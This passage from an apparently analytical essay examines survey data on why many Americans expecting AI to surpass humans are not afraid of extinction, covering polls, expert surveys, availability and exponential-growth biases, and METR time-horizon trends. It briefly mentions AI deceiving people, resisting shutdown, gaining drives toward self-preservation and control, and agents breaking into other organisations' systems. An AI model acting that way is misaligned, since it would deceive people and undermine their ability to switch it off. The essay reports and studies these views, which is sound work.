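percentage points of that 37% did not tick "scared". At least four in ten of the people who were concerned about human extinction, in other words, did not say they were scared. The true share is probably higher, because some of the people who ticked "scared" must have been thinking of their jobs or of deepfakes.

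Asking people to tick words from a list may understate fear, because someone who ticked "concerned" might see no need to tick "scared" as well. On the other hand, someone who feels very little might say "somewhat concerned" out of politeness when asked about the end of the human race. If men are more embarrassed than women to admit fear, embarrassment doesn't seem to be the main reason people left "scared" unticked, because 22% of men and 22% of women ticked it. Older people were more likely to tick it (26% of those aged 65 and over, against 15% of those under 30).

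Opinions of AI got worse between March 2025 and April 2026, but fear barely changed. The share of people who expected AI's effects on society to be *very* negative rose from 17% to 24%, while the share who said they were "scared" rose by one point, well within the margin of error. People also used AI more, with the share using it at least daily rising from 12% to 18% and the share who never used it falling from 31% to 26%. Sam Harris had noticed the same gap in himself between how he judged AI and how much he feared it. The survey answers all predate the summer of 2026, so fear may have risen since.

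Surveys disagree about whether people more familiar with AI worry more about it. In 2023, 63% of Americans who used AI tools somewhat or very often told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. According to MarketingProfs, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned in late 2024, 13 points above the average. But the Chapman survey of 2026 found that heavy users worried less. That survey covered a much wider set of fears, which may explain the difference. It is also possible that frequent users in 2023 were mostly enthusiasts who had read about the risks, whereas by 2026 many were ordinary office workers.

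### Political priority and behaviour

A danger that frightens people should affect what they want from politicians. In The Argument's poll of registered voters, which ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but just 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did list AI. AI was therefore a top issue for roughly 7% of the people who thought extinction likely (2 ÷ 27) and roughly 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73).

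The numbers are so small that rounding could change either figure by several points, but thinking that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have made little difference to people's priorities. Some respondents may have called extinction likely without having thought about it before. Others may have meant it but seen nothing that they or their government could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press for its October story, brought up the film *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people. He said he couldn't control where AI would end up. His main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

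People seem much more concerned about AI when pollsters ask about AI policy by itself. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, published the day before The Argument's poll began, Balara (2026) reported that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In September, 48% of Politico's respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Respondents can call an issue urgent without ranking it against others, whereas putting AI among their top two issues means leaving out something else, such as prices or health care.

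An issue that ranks low in polls can still become important later. Jain compared AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights in the United States, polls had shown that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. He thought opinion on AI could shift just as suddenly if people began to see the harm in their own lives.

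By the second half of October 2026, AI had become an important topic in several close midterm races, including those for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan, according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, an article on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Much of the argument was about the data centres used to run AI. In March, 65% of Americans already opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise.

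People keep using AI despite their worries. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 48% of registered voters said they used it at least monthly, up 6 points from June, even though worry had grown over the previous two years. This is only weak evidence that the worry is shallow, because one person giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to prevent human extinction.

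## Does disbelief explain why some people are unafraid?

If people are calm because they doubt that AI will surpass human intelligence, doubters should be calmer than everyone else, and calm people should mention this doubt when asked why they are calm. The evidence for both predictions is mixed. Some people are calm for this reason, but in a 2023 American poll that asked about both belief and worry, more than half of the calm people thought AI was at least moderately likely to surpass human intelligence.

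### Calm people who expect it

In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults online and adjusted the results to match the adult population. Sixty-seven percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people eventually, including about 40% who thought it at least highly likely. When asked how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and on society, 72% said only a little or not at all.

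These figures limit how much of the calm could come from doubt. Even if all of the 33% who thought it less than moderately likely were calm, that leaves

72 − 33 = 39

percent of adults who were calm and thought AI was at least moderately likely to surpass people. They make up at least 54% of everyone who was calm (39 ÷ 72).

The same figures put an upper bound on how much worry would spread if the doubters changed their minds. The best case for the claim that disbelief explains a lack of fear is that no doubter worries about AI. The 28% of adults who worry would then all be among the 67% who expect AI to surpass human intelligence, so 42% of that group would worry (28 ÷ 67). If every doubter joined that group and worried at the same rate, worry would rise from 28% to 42% of adults, and 58% would still not worry.

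A defender of the claim could count only the 40% who thought superintelligence highly likely as believers, since the reviewer in The Argument was writing about what people *really* believe, and "moderately likely" leaves plenty of room for doubt. Up to 70% of believers could then be worried (28 ÷ 40), and doubt could account for most of the calm. But this again assumes that nobody else worries about AI, which is implausible, since people can worry about their jobs without expecting superintelligence.

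YouGov's March 2025 figures give a similar limit for concern about extinction. Since 49% of Americans were unconcerned and only 24% doubted that AI would surpass people, doubters were at most about half of the unconcerned. Even if all the doubters and all of the 17% who were unsure were unconcerned, about 8% of Americans expected AI to surpass people and were not concerned about extinction. The true share is probably higher, because some doubters must have been concerned.

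### What worry depends on

Rethink Priorities also used a regression to estimate how closely each answer was linked to worry when the other answers were held constant. It controlled for age, sex, race, region, education, income and party. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried much more. Worry was less closely linked to thinking that AI would probably cause extinction within 50 years, and least closely linked to believing that AI will surpass human intelligence.

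This is a poor test of the claim, though it seems to count heavily against it. If the claim is right, someone who comes to believe that AI will surpass us should start to think extinction more likely, and worry for that reason. A regression that holds the extinction answer constant removes this effect. It compares, say, two people who both think extinction moderately likely and differ only in whether they expect AI to become more intelligent than people. Even if the claim is right, there is no reason to expect one of them to worry more than the other.

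The regression does suggest that the prospect of a more intelligent machine worries people little by itself, apart from the harm they expect it to do. Many people who expect AI to surpass us don't expect that harm. Only 22% of adults in the poll thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years, so at least two-thirds of those who expected AI to surpass people, or 45% of all adults, did not. Some of them may have expected AI to take longer than 50 years to overtake us, but probably not most.

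Another way to separate the two beliefs is to ask people to assume the technology is possible. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, describes a survey in which 2,000 Americans were asked to suppose that somebody could one day develop human-level AI and to judge its overall impact on humanity. Of these, 34% expected harm, including 12% who thought the impact could be extremely bad, possibly including extinction. More than a quarter expected it to be good, and 18% didn't know.

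When respondents were asked to assume human-level AI, 12% chose the worst outcome. If disbelief were all that kept people from fearing AI, that share should have been far higher. However, respondents could pick only one outcome, so a person who saw a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of great prosperity might reasonably have picked "good". The question was also about human-level AI, which is less alarming than superintelligence.

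Few of these respondents seem to have been disbelievers. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 54% chance of existing by 2028 and an 88% chance by 2068. Their opinion of whether to build it depended much more on what they thought would follow. The correlation between the impact people expected and their support for development was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. Supporting development is not the same as being unafraid, but this result suggests that people's attitudes to human-level AI are closely connected with how they think it would turn out.

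### Comparing groups of people

YouGov published the answers to its March 2025 poll by age and sex, but it did not publish a table showing how concerned the doubters were about extinction. The table below gives the share of each group who thought AI had surpassed or would surpass people, the share who trusted AI at least a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and the share concerned that AI would end the human race.

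| Group | AI has surpassed or will surpass people | Trust AI to make ethical decisions | Concerned about extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 66% | 26% | 36% |
| Women | 55% | 22% | 37% |
| 18–29 | 60% | 41% | 27% |
| 30–44 | 65% | 31% | 42% |
| 45–64 | 58% | 15% | 41% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 12% | 35% |

Men were 11 points more likely than women to expect AI to surpass people, but no more concerned about extinction. The youngest adults were the least concerned by a wide margin, although they were about as likely as everyone else to expect AI to surpass people. They also trusted AI the most, but that may not explain their lower concern, because people aged 30 to 44 trusted AI more than older people did and were at least as concerned as they were.

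These averages for men and women don't show whether the same individuals expected AI to surpass people and were concerned about extinction. If everyone who was concerned also expected AI to surpass people, then 55% of the men who expected this were concerned (36 ÷ 66), as were 67% of the women (37 ÷ 55), and no doubters were. The claim would then be entirely right about individuals, and the table would look as it does. But the table would also look the same if almost everyone who was concerned had doubted that AI would surpass people or been unsure, since 34% of men and 45% of women gave those answers.

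The Rethink Priorities poll has the same difficulty. Women doubted more than men that AI would become more intelligent than people, but more of them supported a pause in AI research. Older people were also more doubtful and thought extinction less likely, as we would expect if doubt explained a lack of fear, but the oldest group was the most supportive of a pause.

Groups that differ in their knowledge of AI fit the claim better. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, scored people on how well they could tell what AI can already do. It also asked whether anyone would develop "superhuman AI", which it described in similar terms to superintelligence. Among high scorers, 77% thought someone would, and 79% considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to. Among low scorers, the figures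 were 54% and 48%.

So the group that most expected superhuman AI also took the danger most seriously. But disbelief is not the only possible explanation for this pattern. Some of the questions used to calculate the score were about whether AI can deceive people or act to prevent a shutdown, so knowing about dangerous behaviour raised a person's score. Low scorers also found the benefits less persuasive. For example, 68% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of high scorers. They may have been less inclined to call anything a good reason, perhaps because they had thought less about the subject.

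People with high scores answered differently from people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert. Of the latter, 36% thought that government action or limits to the technology would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 17% of people who claimed only a basic understanding. They were also among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development, with 46% in favour. Doubt and lack of fear do seem to go together here, but 59% of this group expected superhuman AI, so some of them must have supported unrestricted development while expecting it to happen.

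### The reasons people give

Another approach is to ask people why they are not alarmed. In May 2023 many AI researchers and executives signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That August, Rethink Priorities published *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, based on a survey that showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and asked them to explain their response. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and an explanation could fall into more than one.

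| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Few people said outright that AI could never be capable enough. The 5% counted under that heading included some who thought AI would be harmless because it lacks feelings or consciousness, but an AI could lack both and still be more intelligent than people. Adding those who said "not yet" and those who mentioned science fiction brings the total to at most 29.5%, which is the figure if nobody gave more than one of these reasons.

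Much of the "not yet" group doubted that powerful AI would arrive soon but did not deny that it would ever exist. One person thought AI might become dangerous in the distant future. Another, who could not get Siri to transcribe text messages reliably, felt that we were not close. A third remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years later everyone was still here. These people would probably worry more if they thought AI was improving quickly. Their answers are the study's best evidence that doubts about progress keep people calm.

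The 23.4% who simply said that AI would not cause extinction are harder to classify, because they may have doubted that AI would ever be powerful enough or believed that powerful AI would be safe. Doubt about AI's capabilities could account for up to about half of the disagreement if all of them had the first reason in mind, but less than a third if none did.

The statement itself must have increased the share who mentioned other priorities, because it compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many people objected to that comparison. Climate change also came up often, and younger people were more likely than older people to say that something else mattered more (43.3% versus 27.8%). Someone might be fairly worried about AI and still want governments to deal with climate change first.

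Rethink Priorities warned that respondents might have been justifying an opinion they had formed for other reasons. The sample was young, with a median age of 30 among those who disagreed, and the researchers did not weight it to match the population, so the survey is better evidence of which reasons exist than of how common each one is. It also leaves out people who agreed with the statement but were unafraid. There were probably many of them, since 59% of Americans had agreed with it in an earlier, representative survey by the same organisation, but only 28% worried about AI at least a fair amount in the April poll.

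### Why experts disagree

AI experts should be more likely than the public to have considered both how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academic researchers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

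Experts who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the other, but the correlation was only 0.33, so views about how far away AGI is accounted for about 11% (0.33 squared) of the variation in views about whether people overstate the risks. Even that may be too high an estimate of the effect of doubt, because the words "worth worrying about" already express a lack of worry. The survey also included ten safety researchers, who on average disagreed strongly with both statements. A small group like this can produce a correlation in the whole sample even if the two views are unrelated among everyone else.

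On the other hand, inconsistent answers make correlations look weaker than they are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) compared the answers that about 1,100 Americans gave, roughly four months apart, to a question about AI's impact on the country. The correlation between their earlier and later answers was 0.64. If Field's experts were equally inconsistent on both statements, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear in the survey as

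0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32,

almost exactly what Field found. Experts probably have steadier opinions than the public, so the true figure is likely to be somewhere between 0.33 and 0.5. Doubt about AGI would then account for between a tenth and a quarter of the differences in how seriously experts take the risks.

Beliefs about control also matter. Field found that experts tended towards one of two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Experts who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were somewhat more likely to think that people could always turn AI off. Many experts therefore have more than one reason to be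 calm, and would still have another if they gave one up.

Experts who knew less about AI safety research were less concerned. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to say that people overstate the risks (a correlation of −0.23) or that people can always turn AI off (−0.30). Similarly, 15% of the experts familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves) thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

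Familiarity with instrumental convergence had no clear relationship with thinking that AGI was too far away (−0.14, which could easily be chance). So experts who know the safety literature seem to differ from other experts mainly in their beliefs about control, and much less in whether they expect AGI soon. Field suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. It is at least as plausible that scepticism causes unfamiliarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

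People who know a lot about AI are not generally more pessimistic about it than the public. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that AI experts were more positive about AI than other Americans, and the data that GovAI compared showed a similar difference. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, while the public's combined forecast reached 50% by 2026. The researchers answered a stricter question, about machines that outperform all humans at all tasks, but the GovAI report argues that this does not explain a gap of 35 years.

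The researchers were also more positive about the effects of human-level AI. On average they gave a 27% chance that it would be extremely good for humanity and a 9% chance that it would be extremely bad. They seem to have had a better opinion of the technology itself. The question asked them to assume that human-level AI existed, so their belief that it was further away should have had little effect on their answers.

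### Fear of what people will do with AI

Some people doubt superintelligence and are afraid of AI anyway, which also counts against the claim. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, more people feared human misuse of AI (52%) than autonomous agents (33%). Fear of autonomous agents doesn't depend on superintelligence either, since the agents that broke into other organisations' systems that summer were not superintelligent.

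Many of the harms Americans expect from AI are of this kind. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 69% thought AI would have a negative impact on personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on employment. Birnbaum reported that 70% of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll thought AI would reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier.

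Doubters can have these fears too, so any link between believing that AI will surpass human intelligence and being worried would look weaker in polls that ask about AI in general. One person who disagreed with the CAIS statement thought the greater danger came from governments "using the tech on their own people". Doubt about AI's capabilities may even partly explain why more people fear misuse than fear AI itself, in which case it would have more effect on what people fear than on how afraid they are.

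### Control, benefits and inattention

Trust in human control does not seem to explain much of the public's calm, because there is little such trust. Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* reported that 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll had little or no trust in AI company executives. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that Americans also had little confidence in either political party to manage AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 27% use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions without human supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

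However, a person can distrust AI companies and still think that anyone could unplug a dangerous machine. One person in the Rethink Priorities study of reasons, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why people couldn't just shut off the computer running it. That belief probably matters more among experts. 35% of them told Field that people can always turn AI off, while only 8.8% of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement mentioned control.

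Expected benefits explained people's lack of fear better in 2023 than they do now. In April 2023, 48% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that AI would do more good than harm, and 31% expected more harm. By 2026, a majority in both Quinnipiac polls expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The questions differ, but few people now seem unafraid because they expect AI to benefit them overall. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 18% expected AI's impact on the United States to be positive. Medical research is a large exception, with 57% expecting AI to help it and 16% expecting AI to harm it.

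In the same survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. Among those non-users, 47% had heard little or nothing about AI, compared with 9% of heavy users. So people who pay little attention to AI are not necessarily relaxed about it, and many have a low opinion of it.

Inattention fits better with how little people worry in daily life. It can explain how someone expects AI to surpass human intelligence, distrusts the companies building it, and still hardly thinks about it from week to week. It would also explain why so many people who disagreed with the CAIS statement wanted to deal with something else first. However, Rethink Priorities did not ask how much people worried about other dangers. Perhaps 72% of Americans also worry little or not at all about nuclear war on an ordinary day,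 although few of them doubt that nuclear weapons exist.

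## How much progress do people expect, and why are large jumps hard to picture?

A person can expect AI to surpass human intelligence one day and still expect the next ten years to change little. Many Americans gave answers of this kind when YouGov surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals in various kinds of work, and how it will compare in ten years. The table shows the share who said AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

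| Work | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

On average across the full list of 22 kinds of work, 19% thought AI was already better and 23% thought it would be in ten years. Each respondent rated a random 15 of the 22, so about 750 people rated each one, and a change of two or three points for any one kind of work could easily be chance. But the share rose for everything except translation, so people probably expect some progress, though not much.

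Very few expected a large jump. On average, 5% said AI was already "much better than people", and 8% said it would be in ten years. Even for translation, where that answer was most common, the share rose only from 19% to 21%.

These results are compatible with YouGov's March 2025 poll, in which 60% thought AI already was or would become more intelligent than people. YouGov's question set no deadline, and it compared AI with people in general, who are easier to outperform at surgery than a professional surgeon is.

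### Other explanations for the flat answers

YouGov asked the two questions one after the other in the same format, so some respondents in a hurry may have ticked the same boxes twice.

Expectations seem to have fallen since 2023, and repetition doesn't explain why. In June of that year, YouGov asked 2,000 US adult citizens how AI would compare with professionals in a decade. By April 2026, the share who expected AI to be better had fallen from 55% to 45% for translation, from 46% to 40% for predicting the weather, from 43% to 37% for creating software, from 16% to 14% for therapy, and from 16% to 13% for complex ethical decisions. The later respondents were looking three years further ahead and had seen three more years of progress, so if anything the figures should have risen.

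Perhaps people now expect progress to stop. If someone thinks chatbots have already achieved most of what they ever will, they would give the same answer for 2026 and 2036. YouGov did not ask for reasons, so its figures can't separate this group from the people who just repeated their first answer.

Growing dislike of AI could also have lowered the ratings. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 54% in June 2023 to 64% in April 2026, even as fewer expected it to be better than the people doing those jobs. These views are compatible, since an employer might replace a worker with something worse but cheaper. But the rise in expected job losses suggests that the lower ratings did not come from a belief that AI would matter less. In the 2026 poll, 61% said it would affect society "a lot".

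People may also mean more than skill when they call someone a better judge or therapist. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience (the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view) to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task that most researchers thought required subjective experience.

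The public's median estimate was a 30% chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by 2034. Someone who doubts that AI will have subjective experience by then, and thinks therapy and judging require it, will expect little progress in either, however quickly AI improves at everything else. This fits YouGov's results for therapy (10% now and 14% in ten years) and judging court cases (10% and 13%). It is less likely to explain the equally small change in software.

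### Public and expert forecasts

The public has sometimes expected faster progress than specialists have. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, published by GovAI, Americans expected human-level AI decades earlier than AI researchers did. The computer scientist Toby Walsh found a similar difference, with a median date of 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among readers of a news article about AI. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were a little more cautious than everyone else, giving human-level AI a median chance of 73% by 2068, compared with 88%.

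Few of these respondents probably held firm views. A quarter put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 30% or less, and another quarter put it at 70% or more. The median, 54%, is close to the "fifty-fifty" that people often give when they have no idea. Only 23% of YouGov's respondents expected AI to beat professionals by 2036. Professionals are harder to beat than typical people, but that share should still have been far higher if most Americans really expected human-level AI by 2028.

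Whether the public expects more or less from AI than experts do also depends on the outcome in question. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (2024) compares 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI would do within ten years. Ratings are shown here on a scale from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen").

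| In ten years, AI... | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| is more intelligent than humans | +18 | −6 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | −24 |
| has its own consciousness | −11 | −52 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +79 |
| improves our health | +20 | +69 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | +39 | +87 |

The public found the dramatic statements more plausible than the experts did and the practical ones less plausible, partly because the public's answers stayed closer to the middle of the scale. The public's score for "more intelligent than humans" was only slightly above its average of +13 for all 71 statements, while the experts' score was well below their average of +25. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so the difference on "more intelligent than humans" could be due to chance, but the differences on losing control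 and on destroying humanity are too large for that.

The same survey gives a little evidence on whether belief and fear go together. Members of the public who thought the developments were more likely also tended to see more risk to themselves, but the correlation was only 0.21, so expectations accounted for about 4% of the variation in perceived risk.

Americans now expect less measurable progress in AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, from November 2025, describes a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI. Its members include AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, the public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

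For example, 6% of the public and 23% of experts expected AI to master FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026. So the experts also expected too little progress. Their median forecast for the best score in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems was 14%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that later results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

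The public also changed its mind less than experts and superforecasters did during a year of rapid progress. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's rose from 7.18 to 7.25. These members of the public are unusually engaged, since most had taken part in earlier research, so other Americans may have changed their minds even less.

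None of these surveys measured how easily people could picture a much more capable AI or how well they could project growth. Psychologists have studied both abilities in other settings, and their experiments suggest some reasons why people might expect too little progress, though applying those results to AI is an inference.

### Judging likelihood by what comes to mind

People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. For *Availability* (1973), they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. But words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 of the 152 people judged first place more common for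 most of the letters.

Nobody can remember an example of superintelligence, so people have to imagine one. *The simulation heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) proposes that people judge how likely an imagined event is by how easily they can picture a story that leads to it. When asked to imagine how a fatal car accident might have been avoided, most people changed something unusual about that day back to normal, such as the driver's route home. Few added a new unusual event. A story in which AI overtakes every human expert needs many unusual events, so people may find it hard to picture and judge it unlikely.

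Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event* (1978) that people gave a candidate better chances if they had imagined him winning than if they had imagined his opponent winning.

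An experiment with a made-up disease is closer to the case of superintelligence. In *Imagining can heighten or lower the perceived likelihood of contracting a disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. Students who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were *less* likely to catch it than students who had only read about them.

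If the same thing happens with AI, a person who tries and fails to picture a mind far beyond any human's may come away more doubtful than before. A slightly better translation program is much easier to picture. However, the students knew nothing about the disease except what the researchers told them. Someone thinking about AI can also draw on the news, experts' opinions and their own use of chatbots, so ease of imagining may affect their judgment less.

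YouGov's results only partly fit this explanation. Driving had the second-largest increase, and driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, so people can easily picture more of them. But the share expecting AI to beat professionals at surgery rose almost as much, from 14% to 21%, and few people have seen a robot operate without a surgeon.

People can also easily picture an AI catastrophe, because films have shown them several. This may be why the German public considered AI escaping human control more likely than the experts did. But people probably can't picture the steps that would lead from today's chatbots to the killer robots in films.

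A detailed story of how AI takes over the world could make people overestimate the danger, because each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as described. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The average estimate was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations, and its average was 0.47%. The combination can't be likelier than the break alone, but the invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break.

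### A scale that ends with the cleverest human

People usually judge intelligence by comparing humans with one another, which makes it hard to picture anything much smarter than us. Intelligence tests also score people relative to other people. Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that most of us therefore put the village idiot at one end of the scale and Einstein at the other. He thought the two would be almost at the same point on a scale that included mice, chimpanzees and every possible machine. If so, AI could seem stupid for decades, then move quickly from the village idiot's level to Einstein's and beyond.

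Chess has a scale with no human ceiling. Under the Elo rating system, a player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points higher is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A chess player facing an opponent rated 600 points higher has an expected score of about 3%, even if that player is the world champion. The best chess programs are now several hundred points stronger than any human. Few people find this hard to believe, perhaps because they have seen it happen and because "much better at chess" has an obvious meaning. No comparable rating exists for intelligence in general.

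But chess is also evidence against Yudkowsky's picture. By the late 1950s, programs could play a complete game at the level of a poor human player. It took about 40 more years, until 1997, for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Crossing that gap may take less time in other skills, but that doesn't follow from the claim that all humans are close together on some larger scale.

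The surveys have the same ceiling, because YouGov's highest option was "much better than people". Someone who expected AI to be a little better than the best scientists and someone who expected it to do a century of research in a week would both have chosen it. A longer scale might have revealed some people who expect enormous progress, but probably not many, since only 8% on average chose the highest option.

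### Adding when the quantity doubles

Even someone who can picture a far more capable AI may misjudge how soon it could arrive. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated doubling. Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every four months. Two years contain six doublings, so the length becomes

1 × 2⁶ = 64 hours.

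Someone who sees AI gain one hour in the first four months, and assumes it will gain another hour every four months, expects

1 + (6 × 1) = 7 hours.

After eight months, doubling gives 4 hours and adding gives 3, a difference too small to alert anyone who is adding to the mistake. After two years, the person who adds expects AI to handle about one day's work, when it can handle eight days' worth.

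Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how people extend such a series in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). In one example, they showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to estimate its value five years later. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is roughly 22,000. In some of their tests, two-thirds of people gave less than a tenth of the correct value. The person who adds in the example above would do about as badly, since 7 is 11% of 64. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not improve people's estimates.

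Later researchers found the same bias outside the laboratory. Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to questions about compound interest (*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, 2016). They estimated that about a third ignored compounding completely. Lammers, Crusius and Gast reported that Americans in March 2020 tended to think the number of coronavirus infections was growing by a constant amount (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020).

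AI has improved by repeated doubling on at least one measure, the time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

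Growth has been faster since then. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. This is a 61-fold increase in 29 months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%, but the increase would still be nearly 50-fold. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.2 months.

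A task that takes 64 times as long does not require 64 times the intelligence, and the growth may not last. Most people have also never seen METR's figures. Wagenaar and Sagaria showed their subjects a series of numbers, but most of the people YouGov polled have at best noticed that chatbots make fewer mistakes than they used to. Exponential growth bias distorts people's projections, so it cannot affect those who haven't tried to project AI progress.

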